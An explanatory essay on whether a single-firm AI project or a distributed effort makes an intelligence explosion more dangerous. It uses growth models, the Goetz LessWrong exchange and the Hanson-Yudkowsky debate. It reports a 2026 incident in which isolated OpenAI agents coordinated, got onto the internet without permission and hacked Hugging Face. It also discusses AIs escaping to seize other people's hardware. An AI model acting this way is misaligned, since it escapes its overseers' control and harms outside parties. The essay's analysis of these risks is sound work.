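# Would one large AI project inside a single firm be more dangerous than a distributed research effort?

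## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design even better ones. This might happen in a monolithic project, meaning one organisation that holds a large share of the available computing power and develops its AI internally. It might also happen through a distributed effort, meaning AI research split among many organisations, none of which holds most of the computing power. Whether the monolithic project would be more dangerous was an abstract question for decades, but by 2026 it had become a practical one because AI was doing a growing share of AI research inside a few firms. Chan, Winter and colleagues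 report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### One owner, one project, one system

Arguments on this subject tend to conflate the number of hardware owners, the number of projects trying to build the most capable AI, and the number of AI systems doing the work. These can vary separately. For example, a cloud company can host many projects by renting chips to rival laboratories, and several owners can pool their machines in one project to train a single model.

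A single project can run many agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In a 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Because one firm can run many agents, a reason to fear a single giant mind isn't automatically a reason to fear a single giant firm.

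### Four senses of "more dangerous"

"More dangerous" could mean that an intelligence explosion would come earlier, be more likely to happen at all, run faster once under way, or be harder for outsiders to notice and stop.

The arrangement that makes an explosion start earlier may not make it faster or more likely. Suppose two worlds have the same total number of AI chips. In one, a single firm holds half of them; in the other, forty firms hold a fortieth each. The giant firm can run far more AI researchers and experiments than any of the forty, so it plausibly sets off an explosion earlier. But its headroom (how many times more computing power its AI could obtain than it already uses) is only two, because taking every other chip on Earth would double its supply. An AI at one of the forty firms could in principle grow its supply fortyfold. On hardware alone, the later explosion could be the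 faster one. It's hard to say which world makes an explosion likelier without knowing whether forty modest attempts are more likely to succeed than one enormous attempt.

A project that is easier to stop can be harder to notice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could fairly easily sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat already deters such bids. Such sabotage works best against a project with a known location, which a single giant firm would have. But companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of research could happen there without anyone outside seeing it. If the work were spread across forty firms, more people would know something about it, but no government could halt all of it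 by acting in one place.

### Compute and efficiency

Compute is the hardware, and the running time on it, that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas about them. Training is the long, expensive stage in which a developer feeds a model huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Running a finished model costs much less per use, and a large data centre can run many copies of it at once. Developers budget experiment compute, which they use to test research ideas, separately from the compute for final training runs and for serving users.

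Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure covers only the initial training on text. Estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

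A firm that wants to automate its research can benefit from two kinds of efficiency. Better training efficiency yields a more capable model from the same chips, while better running efficiency lets the firm run more copies of a model it already has. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that drop.

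Efficiency gains have differed by scale, which matters a good deal when comparing large and small projects. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues draw on puts progress at about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. They suggest that the owner of a giant data centre may get more out of each new idea. They also suggest that researchers with fast-growing budgets may have looked for ideas that suit big budgets, in which case people (or AIs) confined to modest hardware might have found quite different ones. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the historical record.

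### The feedback loop

A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and methods on existing hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this kind because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

1. AI systems become good enough to do research tasks that human staff used to do, which in effect enlarges the research workforce.
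2. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code.
3. With these, the developer builds systems that are more capable, or cheaper to run, or both.
4. The developer sets the new systems to work on research. The workforce is now larger and better than in step 1, and the next round begins.

Earlier technologies also had feedback loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but people still did most of the work in each round. In AI research, the human share of the work shrinks, so each advance speeds up a larger part of the process than the last.

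OpenAI alone can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may well be wrong at first. Still, it suggests that a single developer's present share of the world's compute would be enough to start the loop.

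Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against rapid AI progress. Returns diminish, because researchers exhaust the easy ideas first and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. A shortage of compute for experiments or data for training could slow software progress. Tasks that are hard to automate could delay everything that depends on them. Some steps, especially long training runs, simply take time.

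### Returns to research effort

In the standard model, whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or r. It measures whether growth in AI research labour outpaces diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) define r as 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples it.

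The model behind this is short. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where λ captures how much additional labour helps and β captures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more (or more able) researchers, so E grows in step with A. Substituting this in, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, and r is the ratio λ/β.

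When r is below 1, diminishing returns dominate and progress slows. When r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel and progress continues at a constant rate. Progress accelerates for as long as r is above 1. That can't last forever, since software eventually reaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central values were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is very wide. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be above or below 1.

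Chan and colleagues worked out what the central values would imply. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the present pace. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end of them progress is running more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. (The clock starts at full automation, and the sum leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers first get to work.)

 

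It would be unreasonable to rely heavily on that figure. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, which misses ideas that one field borrows from another. The data also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the gains they credit to software may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out the improvements developers make to a model after its main training, so the true r could be higher.

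The largest doubt concerns compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the research input at a leading AI company. If AI labour grows rapidly while the stock of chips stays fixed, a simple correction divides every estimate of r by three, to between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion. It is unclear whether this correction is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The answer matters for the choice between one project and many. If compute is that important, a firm can't sustain an explosion through software alone, and its headroom becomes decisive. Otherwise, a firm that already fills its data centres doesn't need more compute.

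The loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for it to do so, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. The actual gain per point since early 2025 is about 9%, and that figure is based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. But the gain per point has been rising. Two of the nine economists wrote in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

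### The time each round takes

The equation for r treats improvement as continuous, when in practice it comes in rounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time and shows how much depends on it. In the continuous model, any r above 1 sends capability to infinity by a finite date. With rounds, that can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, say, only finitely many rounds fit into a year, and no amount of improvement per round can make the curve vertical. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.)

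Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time each generation can take, and sketches an explosion in phases. Progress starts at its human-driven pace, then accelerates as automation shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress settles at a much faster but steady rate of growth. It finally levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still fit a decade of progress into each year. It would also be hard to predict what came next. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in Ord's sense, which depends on the whole curve, including the part not yet measured. Even inspectors with full access to a firm would face that problem, though Ord suggests that governments could at least require leading companies to report their generation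 times.

If AI progress speeds up, a lead of a few months also puts a company further ahead. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead over the nearest rival would equal thirty months of progress at the current rate. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, so a distributed effort could become a race with one project far ahead, even if no project's share of the chips changed.

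## A forum exchange about a Google-sized AI

One of the plainest arguments about how a project's size affects the speed of an intelligence explosion comes from a forum post. On 6 September 2013, Phil Goetz published *I know when the Singularity will occur* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. ("Singularity" is an older name for the moment when self-improving AI far surpasses human abilities.) Goetz wrote that it would happen between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, when Google's servers were least busy. Readers voted the post down to −16. A reader who wrote software at Google replied that an AI of that size would be bad news.

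Goetz didn't stand by the details. He thought Google was more likely than any other single organisation to build the first self-improving AI, and he admitted that he had written confidently to avoid being boring. His serious point was that anyone estimating how fast an intelligence explosion would be should consider the size of the organisation that builds the first AI. He thought a large builder made a very fast explosion, informally called "foom", less likely, while the programmer thought it made one much more likely.

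### The headroom argument

Goetz argued that a giant organisation would probably build the first human-level AI, because large investments had produced the most ambitious firsts of recent decades, such as the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome. A very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but nobody did. The organisation would design the AI for the hardware it owned and switch it on as soon as that hardware was just sufficient. Goetz inferred that the first AI would need roughly a hundredth to a tenth of all the computing power on Earth. Google had installed its millionth server in 2008. He allowed that Google might own less than 1% of the world's processing power, but its machines were far better connected than any collection of hijacked home computers.

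The next step in the argument is that this AI would only just reach human level, because developers would fail many times before they succeeded, and their first success would be only slightly better than their last failure. This would be true whether the AI ran on a desktop in a basement or across all of Google's data centres, though the desktop version would need much cleverer algorithms.

From that starting point, an AI could become smarter by getting more hardware or by redesigning its own algorithms. Goetz considered redesign very hard because the builders would already have made the algorithms as efficient as they could. An AI would have to be smarter than the best human researchers to improve on them, and he expected the first one to be no smarter than an average person. It would not need to be that smart to get more hardware. In the route to foom he considered easiest, an AI about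 as smart as a chimpanzee gets orders of magnitude more computing power, becomes intelligent by brute force, and only then redesigns itself.

A basement AI could gain a lot of hardware by breaking out onto the internet, because almost all of the world's hardware lies outside the basement. A Google-sized AI would gain little that way compared with what it already had. It would have to improve by insight alone, and it would start with less insight than it needed to do that.

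The basement case depends on a hardware overhang, a state in which existing hardware could run far more, or far more capable, AI than current algorithms allow. According to LessWrong's entry on the idea, if someone found a way to run human-level AI on a small fraction of the available machines, the result could be an intelligence explosion or, because software is easy to copy, a massive increase in the number of AIs. Goetz was thinking of a single AI growing smarter and paid little attention to copies.

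### The programmer's reply

Some of the programmer's objections were practical. Google's servers already did plenty of work at night, such as combining logs and mining data, and an AI team would probably have its own large allocation of machines around the clock.

The main objection was that an AI can also free up computing power by becoming more efficient. If a small AI would be dangerous once it had seized a large share of the world's hardware, an AI that starts with such a share should worry people more. It could sharply reduce the computing power it needs while keeping control of its machines. In effect, it would be looking for a way to build the small AI. It would probably succeed before an independent team of humans did, because it would have first-hand insight into how an AI works, enormous computing power and a team of Google researchers to help.

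Goetz had three answers:

- Shrinking a program is much harder than scaling it up. Large websites scale up all the time using general methods, whereas a fundamentally more economical algorithm for a given problem appears perhaps once a decade. Even if shrinking were easy, the large AI would have to do it before it reached the small AI's starting position, so there would be some delay.
- The explosion would indeed come earlier, but "with more advance warning, at least to someone".
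- The large AI would be no better at research than a person, because it would be the first AI built and the first AI is only about as smart as a human.

The programmer conceded that a large AI might take off more slowly if reducing its hardware needs was harder than acquiring more machines, but thought Goetz had given no argument that it was harder. Even if it was, the programmer argued, a large AI would still make an intelligence explosion happen sooner and be much more likely.

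Goetz and the programmer disagree partly because they were comparing different things. Goetz compared a large AI with a small AI that already exists, while the programmer compared a world with a large AI to one in which people are still searching for the small one. An explosion that starts from a large AI could be slower than one that starts from a small AI and still come years before anyone would otherwise have built a small AI. On this reading, both can be right about timing and speed, though they still disagree about likelihood.

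### An example in round numbers

Suppose that all the computers in the world amount to 100 units of computing power. A small AI runs on 0.0001 units, so it could in principle obtain a million times more than it uses. A large AI runs on 10 units and could obtain only ten times more. (These numbers are invented.) To have the same headroom as the small AI, the large one would have to cut its needs to 0.0001 units, a reduction of 100,000-fold. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, that takes

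$$\frac{\ln 100{,}000}{\ln 6} \approx 6.4 \text{ years.}$$

At ten times that pace, it takes under eight months. So Goetz's delay could last most of a decade or less than a year, depending mainly on how much the AI speeds up research into its own efficiency.

The sixfold rate is realistic for training. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, or slightly more than sixfold a year. But Goetz's argument is about the efficiency of running AI, where prices suggest faster progress. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction would take about four and a half years. The rate varies a lot by task, however. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates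 of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems, which would mean a wait of between three and a half and ten years. These times are probably too short for software alone, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, and cheaper chips don't shrink a program.

Goetz was too pessimistic about shrinking programs in general. Computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, according to a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers cited in LessWrong's entry on overhang. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000, so the gain from algorithms about doubled every year. One planning problem is weak evidence about AI, and at that pace a 100,000-fold cut would still take sixteen years. But it is a good counterexample to the idea that scaling is routine and shrinking is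 rare. Goetz's evidence that scaling is easy also came from companies adding servers they had paid for, which is different from an AI taking over other people's machines.

On these numbers, Goetz is wrong that a shrunken large AI would be back at the small AI's starting position. It would need 0.0001 units and already have 10, which is 100,000 times what it needed, without taking over any more machines. It would also benefit long before it finished shrinking, because the first tenfold cut would free nine tenths of its hardware for other uses. That cut would take about fifteen months if the AI's hardware needs fell sixfold a year, or under seven weeks at ten times that pace.

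### Who would get there first

The same arithmetic can describe several projects of different sizes. Suppose they all use the same published algorithms, which improve sixfold a year, and each can run a human-level AI once the compute required falls to the amount it owns. The project with 10 units of compute gets there first, and the one with 0.0001 units gets there 6.4 years later. Each year, the ratio of a project's compute to the amount required grows sixfold.

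In the earlier comparison between one firm with half the world's chips and forty firms with a fortieth each, the large firm has twenty times as much hardware as any of the forty, so it reaches human-level AI about 1.7 years sooner. Its headroom is two, compared with forty for each smaller firm. This supports Goetz's view that the larger project starts earlier with less room to expand.

The smaller firms' fortyfold headroom is misleading, though, because all forty firms cross the threshold at about the same time. The hardware one firm's AI might expand into belongs to the other thirty-nine, whose own AIs, by then of similar ability, could presumably help defend it. The same applies to the small AI with a millionfold headroom. By the time anyone can run it on 0.0001 units, the project with 10 units can run 100,000 copies of it. A small AI can have the world's hardware more or less to itself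 only if its makers discover an algorithm vastly better than everyone else's and keep it secret. Goetz thought this unlikely, so he lowered his estimate of foom.

He seems to have been right that the first very capable AI would come from a large organisation. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US economic output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Another commenter objected in 2013 that the algorithm is the hard part of AI, and that Google's machines would matter mostly after someone had found it, perhaps by making the AI take off in a day instead of a month. On the simple picture above, both matter, because better algorithms lower the amount of hardware needed and whoever owns the most hardware is the first to have enough. A truly new idea from a small group could still change who gets there first.

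### One copy does not fill a data centre

So far, the example relies on Goetz's assumption that a large organisation's AI fills its hardware. This made sense for some of the best-known AI systems of the time, because one problem could occupy the whole machine and a larger machine gave better answers. LessWrong's entry cites chess programs, which can use a larger computer to search more moves ahead, and IBM's Watson, which played *Jeopardy!* by running many operations in parallel over huge databases.

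Current AI models are different because training one takes far more compute than running one copy. Once trained, a model needs only a tiny fraction of the chips it was trained on to do one worker's job, so the firm can use the rest to run more copies without having to discover a smaller AI first.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), also at Epoch AI, estimated how many copies of its AI the company could run. They put OpenAI's computing stock at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, with about 44% of it running models and the rest used for training and experiments. The chips running models could perform roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day. They estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so the daily output would be 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a check,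 they multiplied about four billion daily ChatGPT messages by an assumed length of 4,000 tokens and added a quarter for use by outside developers. That came to 20 trillion tokens a day, and they settled on a central estimate of 19 trillion.

It is much less clear how many tokens amount to a day of human work. One of their methods uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. Their other method uses software tasks from METR, which had measured how long each takes a person. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, they got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan and colleagues adapted this method to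 AI research tasks to get their estimate of 20 million researchers.

These numbers are very uncertain. An older approach, which divides a firm's computing power by a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, gives only about 100,000 workers. Denain and colleagues counted workers only on tasks that AI could already do, so they were not claiming that GPT-5 could replace 7 million employees. But they estimate that all the frontier AI companies together employed about 10,000 people, so even 100,000 workers would be about ten times as many.

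Suppose the example's firm with 10 units also uses 44% of its hardware to run models and gets 7 million workers from it. Each worker then uses about 0.0000006 units, about 1/160 of what the supposedly small AI uses. With only 400,000 workers, each would still use one-ninth as much as the small AI. The firm's AI is therefore large only during training, but Goetz's argument works only if it is also large when the firm runs it.

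More recent estimates are higher. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates AI hardware production from 2025 through 2027, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits chip production, and multiplies it by the number of agents each chip could run. Agents using the most capable models, working day and night, could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A firm with a tenth of that hardware could have the equivalent of 14 million to 70 million. Running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on all of the hardware could match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, at least eleven times as many as with the most capable models.

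Most of this hardware is already in use. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so the programmer's scepticism about spare capacity on Google's servers applies to AI data centres too. A firm that turned millions of copies into researchers would have to take chips from paying customers or other work. That would be expensive, but its managers could decide to do it, whereas an escaped AI would have to take its hardware from unwilling owners.

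The number of copies a firm can run also grows even if the AI invents no new algorithms. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### What the copies can and cannot do

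Goetz might have answered that a million average people can't redesign an AI that the world's best researchers struggled to build. That answer depends on his view that an AI has one overall level of intelligence, and current systems don't fit that view well. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem and can sometimes forecast better than experts which ideas will succeed. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A commenter on *I know when the Singularity will occur* had expected roughly this kind of AI, one that relied mainly on human knowledge and achieved seemingly superhuman things with less than human problem-solving ability. Such an AI could improve parts of its own design long before it was smarter than its designers in every respect.

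There are still good reasons to doubt that 7 million copies would produce 7 million researchers' worth of progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not add up to one genius. People also have to divide research into pieces and combine the results, and some pieces can't begin until others are finished. Phil Trammell argues in a 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that such limits could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

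The copies would also have to share the firm's experiment compute. By Denain and colleagues' figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 600,000 H100s for training and experiments. If all 10,000 employees of the frontier companies had worked there, each would have had about 60 chips. Seven million copies would have less than a tenth of a chip each. They could think harder about each experiment or write better code for it, but they couldn't all run experiments at the scale human researchers do now.

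A firm with a tenth of the world's compute can multiply its research staff a thousandfold once it has a suitable model, but it can increase its experiment compute only about tenfold on existing hardware, even if it takes over everyone else's. How much this slows the firm depends on whether small experiments are informative. Chan and colleagues point out that results from very small training runs can already predict some results at larger scales, and that further research might improve those predictions. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone isn't possible. More efficient algorithms may not help in that case, because the firm would use the savings for larger training runs, which would take larger experiments to improve.

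The small AI also does worse than Goetz expected. In his story, it takes over a vast amount of hardware and becomes smarter by brute force. A current model that did the same would mostly get more copies of itself. It could also spend longer on each problem, which helps up to a point, but Denain and colleagues note that people can do many tasks that AIs can't, however much compute the AIs use. To become much more capable, the escaped model would have to train a successor, which could take months and would work best on closely connected chips. Goetz noticed that scattered computers are a poor substitute for Google's network, so a millionfold increase in raw computing power might be worth far less than that for training.

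### Earlier, faster and likelier

The programmer's strongest claim is that a large AI would make an explosion happen sooner. Goetz accepted this claim, which requires only that the AI add something to the work human researchers would do anyway. If human researchers alone would take 6.4 years to find the small AI, any useful contribution from the large AI would shorten that time.

The standard growth model also supports the programmer on speed. If AI does all the research, a firm with more hardware can run more researchers at the same level of software quality. The model assumes that research output depends on the number of researchers raised to the power λ. With Chan and colleagues' average value of 1.40 for λ, doubling the hardware multiplies the initial pace of improvement by about 2.6. The true effect is probably smaller, because research is hard to divide up and the supply of experiment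 compute is fixed. But as long as λ is above zero, a larger firm starts faster. Goetz's large AI would be slow only if a single copy filled the hardware or if experiments were scarce enough to cancel the advantage of a huge workforce.

The claim that a large AI makes an explosion drastically more likely is harder to defend. In that model, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and r doesn't depend on how many researchers the firm starts with. If r is below 1, millions of copies would find improvements quickly at first and then slow down. A large firm might have a better chance of succeeding before its money ran out or a government intervened, and some discoveries may be possible only at large scale. Both are reasons to expect a somewhat higher probability, but neither follows from the amount of hardware alone.

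Goetz's claim that there would be more warning depends on a gap between the first human-level AI and the explosion. In his version, the gap lasts as long as the large AI needs to shrink itself. If copies were available from the start, the firm could have a huge research workforce within days of finishing a model, and the gap might last only until that workforce produced a better one. The firm's own staff would be the most likely to notice, and Goetz's phrase "at least to someone" leaves open whether they would tell anyone else.

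## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outrun the world

Goetz and the Google programmer disagreed about how quickly a large AI would take off, but both assumed that one organisation's AI might leave everyone else behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had challenged that assumption in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes both exchanges.

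In a local intelligence explosion, one project's AI improves so fast, mostly by its own efforts, that it overtakes the rest of the world. In a global one, many projects trade improvements and the whole AI industry speeds up together, and then the economy does too. A global explosion could also be fast. Hanson thought past trends pointed to a transition, some time in the next century, to economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster. In a later restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected the transition to last roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. Hanson doubted that a single project could do this alone, because innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy.

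### The firm that improves its own tools

Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool. Sometimes a set of tools can be used to improve one another in a cycle. UberTool finds an especially good set and spends millions on repeated rounds of improvement, selling almost nothing in the meantime. When its costs are low enough, it suddenly takes over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement happen, but they usually run out quickly, and by Hanson's count no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

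The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's research team. In his November 2008 post *Friendly Teams*, Hanson recounts that Engelbart understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and had a detailed idea of what those tools would look like. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much. A tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

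A reader in a later thread, *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, suggested that UberTool would fail because it was too small to do all the necessary research and spent too much on productivity and too little on growth. An AI might avoid both problems if it could expand by taking over computers on the internet and people did not slow its work.

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be wide when competitors have very unequal resources or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and narrow when firms buy from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards make leaked information easy to use. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more widely. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more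 easily in farming and industry.

A monolithic project's share of the world's compute is only one of many factors on this list. A firm with half the chips has a big advantage in resources but may not stay ahead for long if its staff change jobs and its rivals can copy its methods. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added a few more. The most important was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

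### A loop that closes inside one system

Yudkowsky argued that, throughout history, whatever was doing the improving had hardly changed. Cats evolved by natural selection but didn't change how it works. Scientists build on one another's discoveries using brains much like those of the first farmers. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next one.

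Yudkowsky compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. If someone pushes it at a constant speed c, its position x grows in a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, the growth is exponential:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=c \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{dx}{dt}=cx.$$

Human progress is already accelerating, so Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself to produce growth faster than exponential. Below some threshold of ability, though, an AI would be too weak to improve itself, and very little would happen.

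Yudkowsky also borrowed a threshold from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is 1.0006, a reaction takes about 1,150 rounds of fission to double, but the rounds can be so short that this takes only a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky concluded that people couldn't count on a warning or time to react.

Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay inside one project because it would be very hard for AI systems to trade what they had learned. Even two AIs running identical code might each see an apple and form their own concept of it, and their thoughts would then effectively be in different languages. Trading would be far harder between AIs with different designs, which would also have trouble sharing improvements to their code. In 2008, developers hardly ever bought knowledge that another AI had already processed, because it was easier to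 collect examples and have a new system learn from scratch. Cheaper computing would make that even easier.

Yudkowsky also thought a project could get a long way without much outside help. In the 2011 debate, he guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from AI capable of an intelligence explosion, and that perhaps only one or two were really important. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. In a 2013 technical report included in the book, he considered a scenario like Goetz's and conceded that a large agency might build an AI on so much hardware that the AI would be hard to speed up. But he found this difficult to analyse because he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms.

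Hanson objected that being able to rewrite yourself is different from knowing which changes to make. He also argued that an economy contains dozens of things that speed one another up, yet the total nearly always grows at a steady exponential rate. If you model only two of them and ignore diminishing returns, you can easily get a curve that goes to infinity. On trade, he argued that new technologies usually start with many designs and then settle on a few. Steam-powered cars, for example, were once a serious option. He expected AI developers with real customers to adopt common standards, which would make sharing much easier.

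By December 2008, Hanson thought "the real sticking point" was whether growth would be local, which he thought depended on the relative importance of architecture and content. Architecture means the few most important features of a system's design, while content means the many small, separable things it knows or can do. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, it's hard to see how one project could get far ahead. But a project could do so if it quickly made a series of powerful architectural discoveries.

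Yudkowsky had a fallback argument that applies to distributed efforts. Even if AIs shared everything and improved together, he said, biological humans couldn't install the improvements, so they would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology while all its neighbours get richer. Hanson thought property rights and other institutions could protect people in such a world. He suggested that developers who worried about losing the race could swap shares in one another's projects, and that insurers could demand tests before a risky AI was released. These measures might work if there were time to set them up and use them, but having many competitors doesn't guarantee that time.

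### How the predictions have fared

In 2023, a LessWrong user searched the book for predictions that could already be checked and judged that Hanson had done a little better overall. The main verdicts were:

| Question | Hanson's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
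| Will AI arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Slightly less likely than not | Probably | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do better methods spread to other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on compute? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
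| Will a few big insights be enough? | No, many small ones matter | Yes | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

The compute question matters most for comparing large and small projects. The reviewer dated the deep learning boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system whose creators used graphics chips to train a far larger neural network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the compute used for training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. That would have greatly surprised someone who expected human-level AI to run on a 2008 desktop. Because training needed so much hardware, large companies built the most capable systems, rather than the small group Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky later said that the need for so much hardware reflected researchers' limitations and wasn't a basic fact about computer science.

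Some readers thought the reviewer was unfair to Yudkowsky. One compared sending modern AI chips back to 2008 without instructions with sending back the research papers without the chips, and thought people with the papers would have got pretty far on the hardware of the day. That is a good argument that algorithms matter, but Yudkowsky also predicted that modest hardware would be enough, and so far the leading systems have needed enormous amounts. The 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 suggests a compromise, in which a capability first appears on a large cluster and later takes far less computing power to reproduce.

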